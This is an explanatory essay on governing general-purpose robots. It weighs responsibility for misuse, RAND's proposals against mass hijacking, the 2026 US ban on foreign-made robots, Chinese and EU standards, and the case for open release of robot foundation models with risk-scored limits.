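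People who sell robots naturally stress these gains. In *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*, Gordon (2025) reports that Deepak Pathak, head of the robotics company Skild AI, expects robots to take over hazardous jobs, fill a shortage of blue-collar workers and eventually make work more optional. Pathak gives no numbers, and he concedes that societies still have to work out how to share the proceeds and that otherwise many people would experience the change mainly as losing their jobs.

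### Who is to blame for misuse

Even a useful invention may be wrong to build if it makes its inventor a party to something terrible. In response to this worry, a roboticist with decades of experience argues that building robots for commercial or artistic purposes is good, while building them for the police or the military is bad. On this view, if someone converts a commercial robot into a weapon, the blame belongs to that person. Engineers can also develop general methods with a clear conscience, as long as the methods have plainly good uses. One example is SLAM, which lets a robot map a place while tracking its own position. If hijacking proves to be a serious danger, that is a reason for someone to work on robot security, and robotics as a whole can continue.

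Much of this is sensible. Without some limit of this kind, the people who smelted the metal and taught the engineers mathematics would share the guilt for every crime. Such a limit also gives engineers a rule they can follow, since they usually know who is paying them. Many already refuse police work. Jackson and Scott (2026) note in *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts* that more than 100 roboticists signed a pledge against research in collaboration with American law enforcement.

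On a rival view, makers are also responsible for misuse they can foresee. Suppose a man threatens to burn down his neighbour's house, and a shopkeeper who knows about the threat sells him petrol. The man is still entirely to blame if he starts the fire, but the shopkeeper has done wrong too. A maker's responsibility depends on how likely the misuse was, how bad it would be, and how easily the maker could have prevented it. A kitchen knife maker knows that a few knives will be used in stabbings, but the chance for any one knife is tiny and a blunt one would be useless.

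Some robot makers have publicly accepted part of this. Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) announces an open letter that the organisation wrote and signed with companies including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and China's Unitree. Open Robotics pledged not to weaponise mobile robots and said it doesn't support others doing so. A maker that thought only the people who convert robots into weapons were responsible would have less reason to take a position, although a company might also sign to protect its reputation.

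Jackson and Scott's paper is a more direct challenge because it concerns uses that engineers consider plainly good. They describe a habit they call "sidepromising", in which researchers develop harmful technology while presenting it as good because of benefits it might one day bring. Their main example is search and rescue, a phrase they found in 155 papers from one major robotics conference over 20 years, and in about 192 from another on human-robot interaction.

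Some of those robots are designed for rescue, such as one with a conveyor belt that carries an injured person inside it. But much of the research covers only the search, and a drone that can find a lost hiker can also find someone who is hiding. Jackson and Scott point to a set of training images, made for rescue work, that includes people running and people who appear to be hiding under cars. They also mention a small robot designed to be fired from a grenade launcher, whose listed purposes include rescue.

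If Jackson and Scott are right, "plainly good uses" is too easy a test, because someone can imagine a good use, such as earthquake rescue, for almost any robot. They would have engineers ask which uses are likely, given who funds the work and who will buy the result. Their best evidence is the ordinary camera drone. Companies made these drones for purposes such as photography, and armed forces later used them on a large scale to drop grenades on civilians. The first makers might reasonably say that they hadn't expected this, but anyone who improves such drones now can't reasonably say the same.

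Another of Jackson and Scott's comparisons is weaker. They write that drones have helped rescue about as many people in total as drone strikes killed in Pakistan in 2010 alone. The United States carried out those strikes with military aircraft, which the veteran's rule already forbids engineers to work on, so the strikes are little evidence of what happens to civilian inventions. Counting a phrase in conference papers doesn't show what became of the research either. Jackson and Scott want reviewers to stop taking promised benefits at face value, and they suggest that publishers mark or remove a promise that hasn't come true after some years, but they don't conclude that rescue drones should go unbuilt.

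Their examples do show that sorting work by customer can rule out beneficial work and allow harmful work. The US Department of Defense has introduced robots that carry wounded soldiers away from danger. The veteran's rule would forbid those robots and permit the camera drone. Judging work by its likely uses would probably classify both better, but engineers would have to forecast those uses, and Jackson and Scott observe that the people best able to predict misuse have the strongest incentives not to predict it.

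Care for the old could become a common justification for general-purpose robots, as rescue is for drones. The Japanese studies support it better than most rescue claims are supported, but they cover hoists and bed sensors, not general-purpose robots. An engineer who relies on this justification should at least check whether care homes are likely customers. According to Counterpoint Research, most humanoids still go to entertainment, research and data collection.

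Defenders of the research also cannot answer every part of the case for a halt by pointing to misuse. A company that replaces its workforce with robots is using them exactly as their makers intended. If citizens gradually lose their influence because nobody needs their labour, there may be no misuser to blame, and the engineer would have to defend the intended use itself. Even when someone is clearly to blame, finding the engineer innocent doesn't settle what a government should allow. A legislature deciding whether to permit a technology has to consider all the harm that will probably follow, including harm for which only the misuser deserves punishment.

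### Does the case for a halt condemn every dual-use technology?

The dual-use objection, which one participant raises in the online discussion *Is it ethical to work on general purpose robots*, rests on the idea that an argument is flawed if it would also have forbidden chemistry, printing and the car. The argument that nobody should build a technology because it could do great harm that nobody can reliably prevent applies to all three.

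Another participant comes close to accepting that consequence, arguing that the world mostly works as it is and that any technology that greatly multiplies what people can do, including mass car travel, has some chance of ending that. The same participant then gives the main counterargument, that standing still is dangerous too because the world already faces threats such as climate change. Japan's shortage of carers is a smaller example, since a ban on new machines wouldn't stop the population from ageing.

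Most people who favour a halt don't go so far, and they don't need to. Governments let almost anyone buy steel but tightly control highly enriched uranium, though both have peaceful uses. So calling something dual-use doesn't settle whether people should make it. The comparison also weakens the veteran's argument, because enriched uranium is plainly useful in power stations, yet few people think this alone should leave anyone free to enrich it.

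The opponents' main reply is still that earlier machines left rulers and owners in need of people. The power loom shows why a general-purpose robot might differ in kind. The loom put weavers out of work, but it couldn't do the jobs they took next. A robot that learns new tasks could compete for those jobs too, and a fully general one might leave displaced workers with no other work.

That difference is real, but it applies to a robot that can do nearly everything, including repairing and building other robots. Figure's household robots are still far from that. Supporters can accept that the final stage would be unlike any earlier technology and still defend current work, much of which would be useful even if robots never got that far. To answer them, opponents have to show that today's research leads to that stage, and that people couldn't stop later, when they would know much more about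 what they were giving up.

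## The case for restricting dangerous capabilities and uses

Governments could let developers go on building general-purpose robots but forbid particular abilities or keep the robots out of particular places. These limits may appeal to someone who wants robots in care homes but fears what else they could do. RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (September 2025) is the most direct plan of this kind. It starts from the damage that robots could do if someone hijacked them in large numbers.

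### Three abilities in one machine

RAND's researchers worry most about robots that combine mobility, skilful hands and an onboard computer powerful enough to run AGI. A hijacked robot missing any one of these is much less useful to an attacker. An arm bolted to a bench can hurt only people within reach. A wheeled delivery robot can go almost anywhere but can't turn a key or open a valve. A robot with legs and hands but a weak computer needs constant instructions from outside, so cutting its connection stops it. A robot with all three could carry out a single order without further instructions, and so could every other such robot with the same security flaw.

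This matters even before anyone builds AGI. Owners may keep robots for years, so a robot sold today with a powerful computer could later run a far more capable model. RAND's researchers warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an enemy. They want governments to act now, while designs and standards are still easy to change.

Their emphasis on the onboard computer already looks dated. The general language models that lead Playground's ranking run in their makers' data centres. A robot with a modest computer and a good connection can use them, so limiting onboard computing power wouldn't keep the most capable models out of robots. Banning wireless connections would, but it has drawbacks too.

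### Design, security and law

RAND arranges its remedies as a pyramid. Safe design is at the bottom. A robot should work safely around people and, if it breaks down, move somewhere harmless, such as a corner of the room, and wait for someone to fetch it. People should monitor the crucial moments of any hazardous job. Security comes next, to stop outsiders from tampering with the robot's body or breaking into its software. Law is at the top and includes liability for makers, compulsory standards, rules for users and, for the worst risks, bans.

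The researchers also borrow a principle from cybersecurity called least functionality. A robot should have only the functions its job requires, because a hijacker can't use an ability the robot doesn't have. A robot that never has to handle objects, for example, shouldn't have hands. Designers would start from the minimum and justify every extra sensor or joint and every increase in strength, speed or computing power.

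The strictness of the rules would depend on where the robot is used. RAND would allow a robot vacuum in most homes and offices with few rules, might regulate it more closely on a military base, and would ban it from the Oval Office, where the risk of spying outweighs the small saving in labour. General-purpose robots would face more rules, and bans in some sensitive places.

A few bans would apply everywhere outside the armed forces. RAND's researchers say governments should forbid the production and sale of armed, generally capable robots that run on AGI. They also suggest governments could ban weapons on all civilian robots and ban fully automated operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials.

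The plan addresses hijacked robots, so it offers little to people who fear the robots' owners. Owners could meet all these requirements and still misuse their robots.

### A home-care robot under RAND's rules

Suppose a company wants to sell a robot to look after an old man who lives alone. It would help him out of bed and the bath, make his lunch and do his laundry. RAND's researchers list example policies for mobile robots, and several would affect this one. The last column shows the likely costs for this household.

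| Proposed rule | Effect in this home | Cost to the household |
|---|---|---|
| Limit speed, range of motion and grip strength | The robot moves slowly and is less likely to pinch him during a lift | It may be unable to open a tight jar |
| Install software only at an authorised, wired charging station | Nobody can change its software over the air or in the middle of a lift | An urgent repair has to wait until it docks |
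| Block wireless signals except from authorised controllers | A hijacker loses the easiest way in | A model in a data centre may be unable to run the robot |
| Keep AGI out of the controller | A narrower AI model plans and moves | It copes less well with surprises |
| Require safe shutdown | A faulty robot moves out of the way | Very little |

Safe design is harder here than RAND's general advice suggests. A robot that breaks down while holding a man over a bath can't just move to a corner. It has to lower him first, with whatever power it has left. The company can weaken the robot's grip to protect his skin, but the robot still needs enough strength to lift him, which is also enough to knock him down.

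The wireless rule would change how companies run their robots, because Physical Intelligence's hosted models and 1X's remote human experts both need a connection to the robot. RAND's exception for an authorised human controller or a supervising authority could cover the remote experts, but apparently not the hosted models. A company that uses a hosted model could instead build a bigger computer into the robot, but that would bring the robot closer to the combination that RAND fears. If a regulator enforced both rules strictly, the robot would be limited to a small onboard model.

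Least functionality works well at first. The man lives in a ground-floor flat, so the robot can have wheels instead of legs. It doesn't need to open the front door, and if his meals arrive ready to heat, it doesn't need to use a knife. A regulator approves this limited robot. A year later his family asks for proper cooking, and customers with stairs ask for legs. The regulator approves each addition because each request is reasonable. Eventually the robot combines nearly all the abilities that RAND hoped to keep apart, although no regulator ever decided to approve a general-purpose robot. To prevent this, the regulator would have to judge what each addition makes possible in combination with the robot's other abilities. RAND leaves the method for doing so to future standards and tests.

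### What specialisation gives up

RAND's researchers admit that there are few, if any, comprehensive "no regrets" options for restricting combinations of abilities. Owners and attackers can use the same abilities, so a more capable robot is both more useful and more dangerous. Wired updates and safe shutdown cost little and make hijacking harder or less harmful, but they don't reduce what the robot can do. Rules that break up a dangerous combination of abilities do, and so remove some of what buyers are paying for.

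Removing one of a general-purpose robot's abilities can take away more of its value than it seems. Suppose a carer comes every morning to wash a man, dress him and give him breakfast. If a robot can do only two of these tasks, the carer still has to travel there for the third, so the robot saves less than two-thirds of the visit. Much of the value of generality comes from doing all the tasks. Removing one ability may also do little to reduce the danger, since a robot that can't use knives is still strong enough to hurt someone. The best limits are on things that ordinary buyers hardly want, such as weapon mounts, high speed indoors and access to military sites.

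Specialisation also makes robots more expensive. Liu (2026) explains in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* that improvements to older automation mostly helped one machine do one job, but developers of general platforms could reuse models, software and data across many jobs. A company that designs a separate body and model for home care has to recover the cost from fewer sales. Liu cautions that the savings from reuse are still mostly potential, because general-model robots are largely at the research, pilot or early commercial stage.

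As a compromise, manufacturers could sell everyone the same robot body and use software to unlock only the permitted tasks. This would keep most of the savings from mass production, but it gives weak protection against hijacking, because an attacker who controls the software may be able to unlock everything else. Hardware limits are the most dependable, since hacking can't make a weak motor strong, but they also reduce the robot's usefulness the most. RAND's preference for specialised robots makes sense if mass hijacking is a serious possibility. If the risk is remote, users give up a lot of usefulness for little added safety.

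### Missing rules and slow governments

Other researchers think the problem lies more in government than in the robot's abilities. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) compared laws in the United States, the European Union and Britain with a list of risks from AI that acts physically. The laws dealt best with physical injury and misuse of data, and contained very little on lost jobs, concentrated power or people's attachment to robots.

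Perlo and colleagues mainly propose certifying robots before sale. The maker of a care robot would publish how it trained the robot, how the robot performed in safety tests and where it is meant to work. Lawmakers could then confine it to those settings. A recorder would save data from the minutes before an accident, and the law would specify in advance who is liable. They suggest borrowing from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which an authorised company, usually the manufacturer or fleet operator, takes on legal liability while a car drives itself.

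Much of this depends on institutions that don't exist yet. Perlo and colleagues write that there are few reliable safety benchmarks and that it isn't clear which regulator should be in charge. Their open questions include whether a robot should be allowed to build other robots, the ability that the stricter definition of a general-purpose robot adds. Their claim that two European rules contradict each other is less convincing. One rule requires makers to keep safety records for a year and the other for at least six months, so a maker that keeps them for a year satisfies both.

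Liu, who directs research on physical AI at an institute in Shenzhen, is more concerned about speed. Governments are slow to notice the effects of robots, slower to respond, and slowest to help the people who lose out. For example, employment statistics still count a carer as employed after a robot has taken over the lifting and the carer's hours have fallen.

Liu would make large users of robots report where the machines work, for how long and on which tasks, and certain changes would trigger a response. In a warehouse example, officials start a review if robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10%, or if a single platform controls more than half of a region's automated capacity. These numbers are only illustrations. The response could include retraining, wage insurance and a competition inquiry, with employers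 paying part of the cost. Companies would also share responsibility according to what they control, so a model's supplier couldn't leave all the responsibility to, for example, a care home that uses the model.

This plan addresses harm from robots that work as intended, which RAND's plan barely covers. A market-share rule would also help officials notice early if one company was gaining control of the machines. But Liu says plainly that the aim is not to block deployment. A care robot could pass Perlo and colleagues' certification, appear in all of Liu's statistics and still have the three abilities that worry RAND.

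The three plans are compatible, and RAND's probably can't work without parts of the other two. A regulator who can't test robots and doesn't know where they are used has no good way to decide which abilities are justified in a given place.

### The pledge not to arm robots

The restrictions that companies and governments have adopted or proposed so far do not closely follow any of these plans. The oldest is the 2022 pledge that Open Robotics signed. According to NPR's *Some leading robot makers are pledging not to weaponize them* (2022), the other five signatories were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Unitree.

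In *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, Boston Dynamics and other companies promise not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them. They also promise to review customers' plans "when possible" and to look for technical safeguards. They say they do not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. The letter uses "general-purpose" in a weaker sense than a robot that learns human tasks, since the term covers machines such as Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot, which police and fire departments were using to assess dangerous situations.

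Unitree's robots have since appeared with guns several times. In 2024, Chinese soldiers training with Cambodian forces used a robot dog with a rifle on its back and Unitree's name on its side. Unitree denied selling to the Chinese military, according to AOL's *Meet the Chinese army’s latest weapon*, which puts the starting price of the company's Go2 dog at $1,600. Unitree's marketing manager told reporters that the company couldn't control what buyers did with the dogs but was considering how to prohibit military use (Newsio, 2024).

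The research firm Kharon describes a Chinese military video in which a robot dog with the Go2 logo fires an automatic rifle at a target. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in August 2026 that an armed version of another Unitree robot had appeared in military drills in Mongolia a few weeks earlier.

None of this proves that Unitree broke its promise, because nobody has shown that the company fitted the weapons or helped anyone else to. But its sales are harder to reconcile with a careful review of customers. The US House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote that Unitree had sold robots to two Chinese universities known for missile, aerospace and weapons research, and had supplied Chinese police for surveillance. The pledge names no one to check on the signatories and sets no penalty for breaking it. It also doesn't bind buyers,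 who could mount a rifle on a $1,600 robot themselves.

Even if every company kept the pledge, it would cover only part of what RAND describes. It matches RAND's suggested ban on weapons for civilian robots, but it does not restrict hands, mobility or onboard computers, and a hijacked humanoid could open a refinery valve without a weapon.

### The American ban on foreign-made robots

On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made mobile robots to its list of equipment that threatens national security. Most electronic devices need the commission's authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list can't get it. News outlets called this a ban on humanoids. eNCA's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* notes that most humanoids sold in the country come from abroad, particularly China.

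The rule covers far more than humanoids. According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a covered robot is one that moves along the ground, can operate at a distance from a person, weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), and has sensors, a network connection and software that controls it. That includes many robot vacuums and lawn mowers, but not fixed industrial arms, cars, drones or medical devices.

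In other respects the ban is narrower than its name suggests. It applies only to new models, so shops can keep selling those already authorised, and people can keep the robots they own. It also doesn't affect federal government purchases, according to the FCC (2026). The maker's nationality is irrelevant, so an American company that builds its robots in China is subject to the ban. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains that a robot generally counts as American if it is built in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of its component costs. The Department of War can grant exemptions, and it will consider whether the applicant is committed to manufacturing in the United States.

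The official reasons overlap with RAND's. The government's security assessment, which the FCC quotes, warns that hostile actors could spy on Americans through the robots or "remotely commandeer" them. RAND had also suggested resisting Chinese dominance of the industry. But the ban depends on where a robot was made, not on what it can do. It blocks a new Chinese vacuum cleaner but allows an American humanoid with all three dangerous abilities, even one with serious security flaws. Because of the federal exemption, the ban also doesn't cover military bases and command centres, where RAND would be strictest, so other laws would have to protect them.

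The American ban also leaves a gap in software. K&L Gates reports that makers of robots already on the market may still make certain software changes for several years, but may not change the hardware without a separate waiver. RAND fears that an enemy could take over a fleet through an update. Forbidding updates would also be dangerous, because known flaws would go unfixed. RAND's rule about authorised wired stations addresses this problem, but the American ban has no similar rule.

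The ban may also slow research. The FCC has proposed lowering the limit on foreign-made robots imported for research and development from 4,000 to 40, according to K&L Gates. Unitree has told investors that its future models may be shut out of the American market, and analysts cited in *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026) predict that American research will suffer. Ma writes for a Chinese state newspaper, but laboratories that rely on cheap imported robots have reason to share this concern.

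Congress is considering similar restrictions. Cleary Trade Watch (2026) reports that a House defence bill also targets humanoids from foreign adversaries. The US House of Representatives' *GUARD Act of 2026* (2026) would give a security agency one year to decide whether certain humanoid and four-legged robots pose an unacceptable risk.

### China's proposed standards

China's industry ministry announced its plan for a compulsory ethics standard for humanoid robots on December 2, 2026. The ministry is taking comments until December 9, so the plan is not yet binding. Stan reports that the companies the standard would regulate, including Unitree, are helping to draft it.

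The standard is aimed at homes, care for the elderly, childcare and public services, so the old man's robot would be a typical case. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) lists the main requirements. The robot would have to keep reminding him that it is a robot while it is switched on. It would need his confirmation before intimate physical contact, and it could not encourage him to become emotionally dependent on it. It would also have to encrypt biometric data, delete stored data within set periods, and protect his privacy automatically in private settings.

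These rules address real problems in care but do little about mass hijacking. The tamper-proof identity code would help investigators trace a robot after an incident, and encryption would make some stolen data useless. Neither would stop an attacker from controlling the robot's arms. The ministry plans eight other compulsory standards, and those on mechanical safety, cryptography and data recording are closer to RAND's layers of design and security.

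China's science ministry issued separate guidelines two days earlier that come closer still. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that developers should provide ways for a person to take over from a robot and to suspend, adjust or end what it is doing. These controls resemble RAND's proposals for human control and safe shutdown, but how well they protect against hijacking depends on whether they still work after an attacker has broken in. Neither the guidelines nor the ethics standard appears to limit how many abilities one robot may combine.

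### Europe's rule on defined tasks

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which Perlo and colleagues discuss, is the existing law closest to least functionality. It forbids a machine to act "beyond its defined task and movement space", and independent assessors check whether machines meet its safety requirements. Most of the regulation applies from January 20, 2027, according to Liu.

Taken literally, the rule conflicts with the idea of a general-purpose robot, which is supposed to learn tasks that nobody defined in advance. A care robot that learned to use the man's new air fryer would have gone beyond its task if the maker had listed only the old oven. If the maker may define the task as "household work", the robot can learn almost anything and the rule restricts very little. European regulators will have to decide how broad a definition to accept, which will determine whether companies can sell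 general-purpose robots in Europe or only robots approved for specific chores.

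## The case for open research with limits on release

Rules about finished robots don't determine what researchers may publish. A developer could meet every requirement for selling robots in Europe and still publish its model weights online, where anyone could load them into a robot that meets none of those requirements. Some researchers want to keep robotics open by default and hold back only the work most likely to help someone do serious harm. Righetti and Boulanin (2025) give the most detailed version of this position in *Is Open Robotics Innovation a Threat to International Peace and Security?* Ludovic Righetti is a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin studies military AI at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

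### What roboticists share

A robot needs software to read its cameras, track its position, plan a route and drive its motors, and few laboratories could write all of it themselves. ROS (the Robot Operating System) is a free set of tools and standards that spares them this work. For example, a mapping program from one university can use pictures from a company's camera. Washabaugh (2026), in *NVIDIA Isaac ROS 5.0 Advances Agentic, Open Source Robotics Development*, describes ROS as the foundation for much of modern robotics. Open Robotics' *2025 ROS Metrics Report* counts 984 million package downloads in 2025, 85% more than the year before, and 1,579 companies known to use ROS. The organisation calls its numbers ballpark estimates, since it doesn't track users and lost most of its data for July.

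Chatbot developers could start with the text on the internet, but robot researchers had no comparable stock of recorded movements, and making one means steering robots through the same chores again and again. Laboratories therefore gain a lot by sharing their recordings. Hugging Face (2026), a company that hosts open AI models and data, counted 26,991 robotics datasets on its site in 2025, up from 1,145 a year earlier. One of them, RoboMIND, has more than 107,000 recordings of real robots doing 479 tasks. The chip maker NVIDIA offers a collection with over 350,000 real and simulated movement sequences and 57 million grasps.

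In a shorter version of their argument, written for IEEE Spectrum, Righetti and Boulanin say that losing resources such as ROS and the Open Dynamic Robot Initiative, which publishes plans for research robots, would devastate the field.

Since early 2025, companies have also published robot foundation models. Physical Intelligence released the weights of π0 in February 2025, with code for running the model and adapting it to other robots. Its π0.5 release left out several components, including the one that predicts the next subtask, according to Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*. In January 2026, Robbyant published the code and base model of LingBot-VLA, along with benchmark data, as *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) describes. Xiaomi released Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in August, with code for training it further, deploying it and testing it, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources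 embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026).

Two more arrived in November. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) announces a model whose weights anyone may download, adapt and use commercially. NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2 and has published 100,000 hours of first-person video of people, about a quarter of the human video that trained the model. It planned to release the weights and code in December, according to 易玉琴 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*

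These releases usually leave out at least some of the training data, and without it outsiders can't rebuild a model or check what it learned from.

The companies' reasons for publishing are partly commercial. Physical Intelligence wanted other laboratories to try π0 on their own robots and report back. Runway writes about American leadership in physical AI. NVIDIA sells the chips these models run on. A company can stop being open when its reasons change, and Physical Intelligence now offers its latest models through a hosted service.

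### The moral case for openness

Hugging Face's *Why I Believe Open Robotics Makes Us Safer, Not Less Safe* (2026) gives reasons that don't depend on anyone's profits, although the company has a commercial interest in openness. It hosts open models and, since buying Pollen Robotics, has also sold open-source robots.

One reason for open research is that outsiders can check results. The essay calls a closed robotics paper "closer to a press release than a contribution to the science". Nobody can properly repeat Figure's trial in 30 rented homes, for example, without Figure's model. If a company publishes its weights, a university can test the same model in local homes, including cluttered flats that the company might not choose.

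The main precedent for this position is cryptography, where public ciphers that anyone could attack proved more trustworthy than secret ones. The comparison holds only partly, because experts can read a cipher's algorithm but not the billions of learned numbers in a robot model, so testers have to infer what the model will do from its behavior. Everyone also wants a flawed cipher repaired, whereas someone who means to misuse a robot model will keep the old copy. Openness is therefore better at exposing accidental faults than at preventing deliberate harm.

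Openness also lets poorer laboratories take part. Robbyant trained LingBot-VLA on about 20,000 hours of recordings, which few universities could collect. Physical Intelligence found that one to 20 hours were enough to adapt π0 to a variety of tasks. An occupational therapist and a local engineering department might be able to record that much to adapt a robot to help patients with severe tremors eat, even if no company saw a market for it.

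The third reason for openness is that it partly addresses the fear that a few owners will control the machines everyone relies on. If every robot in a hospital depends on one company's servers, a fault or a change of policy there can stop them all. The company may also keep recordings of everything its robots see and hear. A hospital that runs its own copy of the weights avoids both problems.

Publishing a model is only a partial answer, because it spreads the use of the model much more than the ability to make one. On Hugging Face, the 200 most popular models of all kinds, or 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of downloads. The best systems also aren't open. On RoboLab-120, a benchmark for robot control, Runway reports that Praxis-1 succeeds 46.2% of the time, while 易玉琴 reports 74.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which took more than 18 seconds for each decision.

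Hugging Face also argues that published code doesn't give anyone a robot army, because nobody can download motors, batteries or a factory. That is true, but it weakens the argument about power, because if hardware is the obstacle, free software does little to help ordinary people against whoever owns the factories and robot fleets.

### How openness helps people do harm

Righetti and Boulanin agree with most of the case for openness and say that closing research indiscriminately would be very damaging. But they worry that open publications, software and designs also save work for people with bad intentions. Someone who wants to build a machine that flies to a target, for example, no longer has to invent stable flight or navigation by camera. Armed forces and militant groups have already built on open drone software, though Righetti and Boulanin note that military use isn't necessarily misuse.

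They think robotics has a harder problem here than nuclear physics or biology. Very few groups other than states can make a nuclear weapon, but any motivated person can assemble a crude mobile weapon from free software and shop-bought parts. Biology also has safeguards that robotics lacks. The preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, screen submissions for dangerous material. Roboticists can upload almost anything, and few of their universities teach them to ask what others might do with their work.

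General models increase the risk of misuse because they are, in Righetti and Boulanin's phrase, increasingly "misuse-ready". Someone with a different robot or a different job in mind can adapt a model that works across many robots and kinds of sensor with much less engineering than a program written for one arm and one job.

Recent results show how little data a robot may soon need to learn a new task. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, reports that in NVIDIA's own tests, GR00T 2 succeeded 71% of the time across 50 tasks after a single demonstration of each, and 95% after five. According to 易玉琴, five demonstrations came to less than three minutes of data, though a robot that is new to the model still needs some general recordings of its own movements. A method that lets a care home teach a robot a new chore in a morning would presumably work for harmful tasks too, unless the developer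 had found a way to prevent it.

Openness also creates security problems. Attackers can study public code for weaknesses or try to add their own, as unknown people did with XZ Utils, a program that comes with Linux. They can also plant misleading examples in a shared dataset. Most ROS users admit they put too little effort into security.

Hugging Face would put the controls on hardware instead. Its model is biosecurity, where companies that make synthetic DNA screen orders. Righetti and Boulanin cite the same industry to support checks on who can get code, because its customers identify themselves and state what the product is for. Whether it makes more sense to control hardware or access to code depends on the robot. Only a few companies make humanoids in any number, so a government could monitor who buys them. Drone parts are too widely sold for that, and a $1,600 robot dog is already closer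 to a drone than to a humanoid in how hard its sales would be to monitor.

### Scoring a release

Righetti and Boulanin propose that researchers estimate the likelihood and severity of misuse before publishing. The likelihood depends on the subject, how finished the work is, and how it is released. Research on swarms is more tempting to misuse than research on surgery, and tested software is easier to misuse than a theoretical paper. A documented public repository is easier to exploit than a paper behind a paywall, or than code so poorly explained that even experts can't run it.

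To judge severity, researchers would ask who or what could suffer, whether the harm would be a single local event or repeated and widespread, and whether it would follow directly from the misuse or only through later consequences. They would then score likelihood and severity from one to three each and multiply the two scores.

| | Low severity (1) | Medium severity (2) | High severity (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
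| Low likelihood (1) | 1: low risk | 2: low risk | 3: medium risk |
| Medium likelihood (2) | 2: low risk | 4: medium risk | 6: high risk |
| High likelihood (3) | 3: medium risk | 6: high risk | 9: high risk |

Righetti and Boulanin rank drone flight software above an open-source surgical robot but don't score either, so the following numbers are only one plausible choice. Building the surgical robot takes precise parts and expert knowledge, and the finished machine stands beside an operating table. There are far easier ways to hurt someone. A likelihood of one times a severity of two gives a score of two, so the designers can publish. Flight software is free and well documented and runs on cheap parts, so misuse is likely enough to score three. A drone running it can repeatedly carry a dangerous load to many places, so severity might also be three, giving a score of nine.

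Each score points towards one of four responses:

- Accept the risk and publish, as with the surgical robot.
- Avoid it by pausing the work or not publishing it, if misuse could be massive and the harm severe.
- Mitigate it with measures that make misuse less likely or limit the damage.
- Transfer it by warning other roboticists, or by alerting a government that can act.

The last of these is a "transfer" only in a loose sense. An insurer that takes on a risk pays for the loss, but a ministry that receives a warning may do nothing, leaving the danger unchanged.

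A score of nine warrants drastic action, yet withdrawing one flight program would achieve little now that others like it have been public for years. The method measures how dangerous misuse would be, but not how much a particular release adds to what a criminal can already get, which anyone deciding whether to publish also needs to know. The score also leaves out benefits. Righetti and Boulanin say researchers should weigh these separately and involve a range of people, because a drone company and villagers under drone attack will see the balance differently.

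The matrix is also poorly suited to rare catastrophes. Suppose a model has a small chance of helping someone seize a country. Its low likelihood and high severity give it a score of three, the same as software that people will certainly use to annoy their neighbours. The grid labels a three as medium risk, but the key printed with it puts scores of one to three in the low band, where a release "may require no action". The key also lists six as both medium and high. These look like slips, but a laboratory that followed the key could approve the kind of release that people who want a halt fear most. A matrix like this is a reasonable way to start a discussion about drones, but laboratories shouldn't rely on it to decide whether to release a powerful general-purpose model.

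### Between open and closed

Most of Righetti and Boulanin's practical advice is about mitigation, because researchers rarely have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

Researchers can explain a result in a paper but leave out the details that would most help an attacker, as scientists did when they wrote about how AI for drug discovery could be misused. Before releasing a dataset of home videos, they can apply differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits what anyone can learn about a single person in the data.

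Staged release is another option, and Righetti and Boulanin give the example of OpenAI's language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Runway followed the same sequence with Praxis-1, which its partners had running on their robots before everyone else could download it. However, Runway's stated reasons for opening the model concern American industry and developers' freedom.

Google already gates access to some of its robotics models. Any developer can use the Gemini model that plans a robot's tasks, but only early-access partners can use the models that produce movements (Google DeepMind, 2026). One of these, which runs on the robot itself, is available only to "a select group of trusted testers" (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, 2026).

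A developer can also release a version with fewer abilities. The incomplete release of π0.5 shows that this is easy, but the limits may not last because Hugging Face's programmers are working to add support for the missing parts. Technical safeguards, such as software that won't run in certain places, may not last either, because someone who holds the code and the weights can try to remove them. Finally, a licence can forbid some uses.

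How much is lost through these limits depends on why someone values openness. Gated access lets an independent laboratory check a company's claims, provided the company doesn't choose only friendly testers. Poorer laboratories can take part too if applying is cheap and quick. But gated access doesn't stop control from concentrating in a few firms, because each firm still decides who gets access and can later withdraw it. People who value openness for that reason need weights they can use without permission.

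### The four-part roadmap

Righetti and Boulanin's wider plan begins with education. They want teachers to cover misuse and security in core robotics courses, for instance while students design a robot for a particular job. Students may treat a separate ethics class as unrelated to engineering.

The second part is incentives. Funders could require a risk assessment with each application. Journals could review these assessments as real contributions, and conferences could give prizes for good ones, which would take little organising.

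The third part, moderation, would change more. Professional societies would sort robotics work into risk levels. Researchers would release low-risk work as they do now, while medium-risk work would face some screening or gating and high-risk work would need further precautions. Mainstream journals and conferences would refuse anything in an "unacceptable" category. A committee would also record real cases of misuse, so that later decisions could be based on evidence of which technologies people misuse and where.

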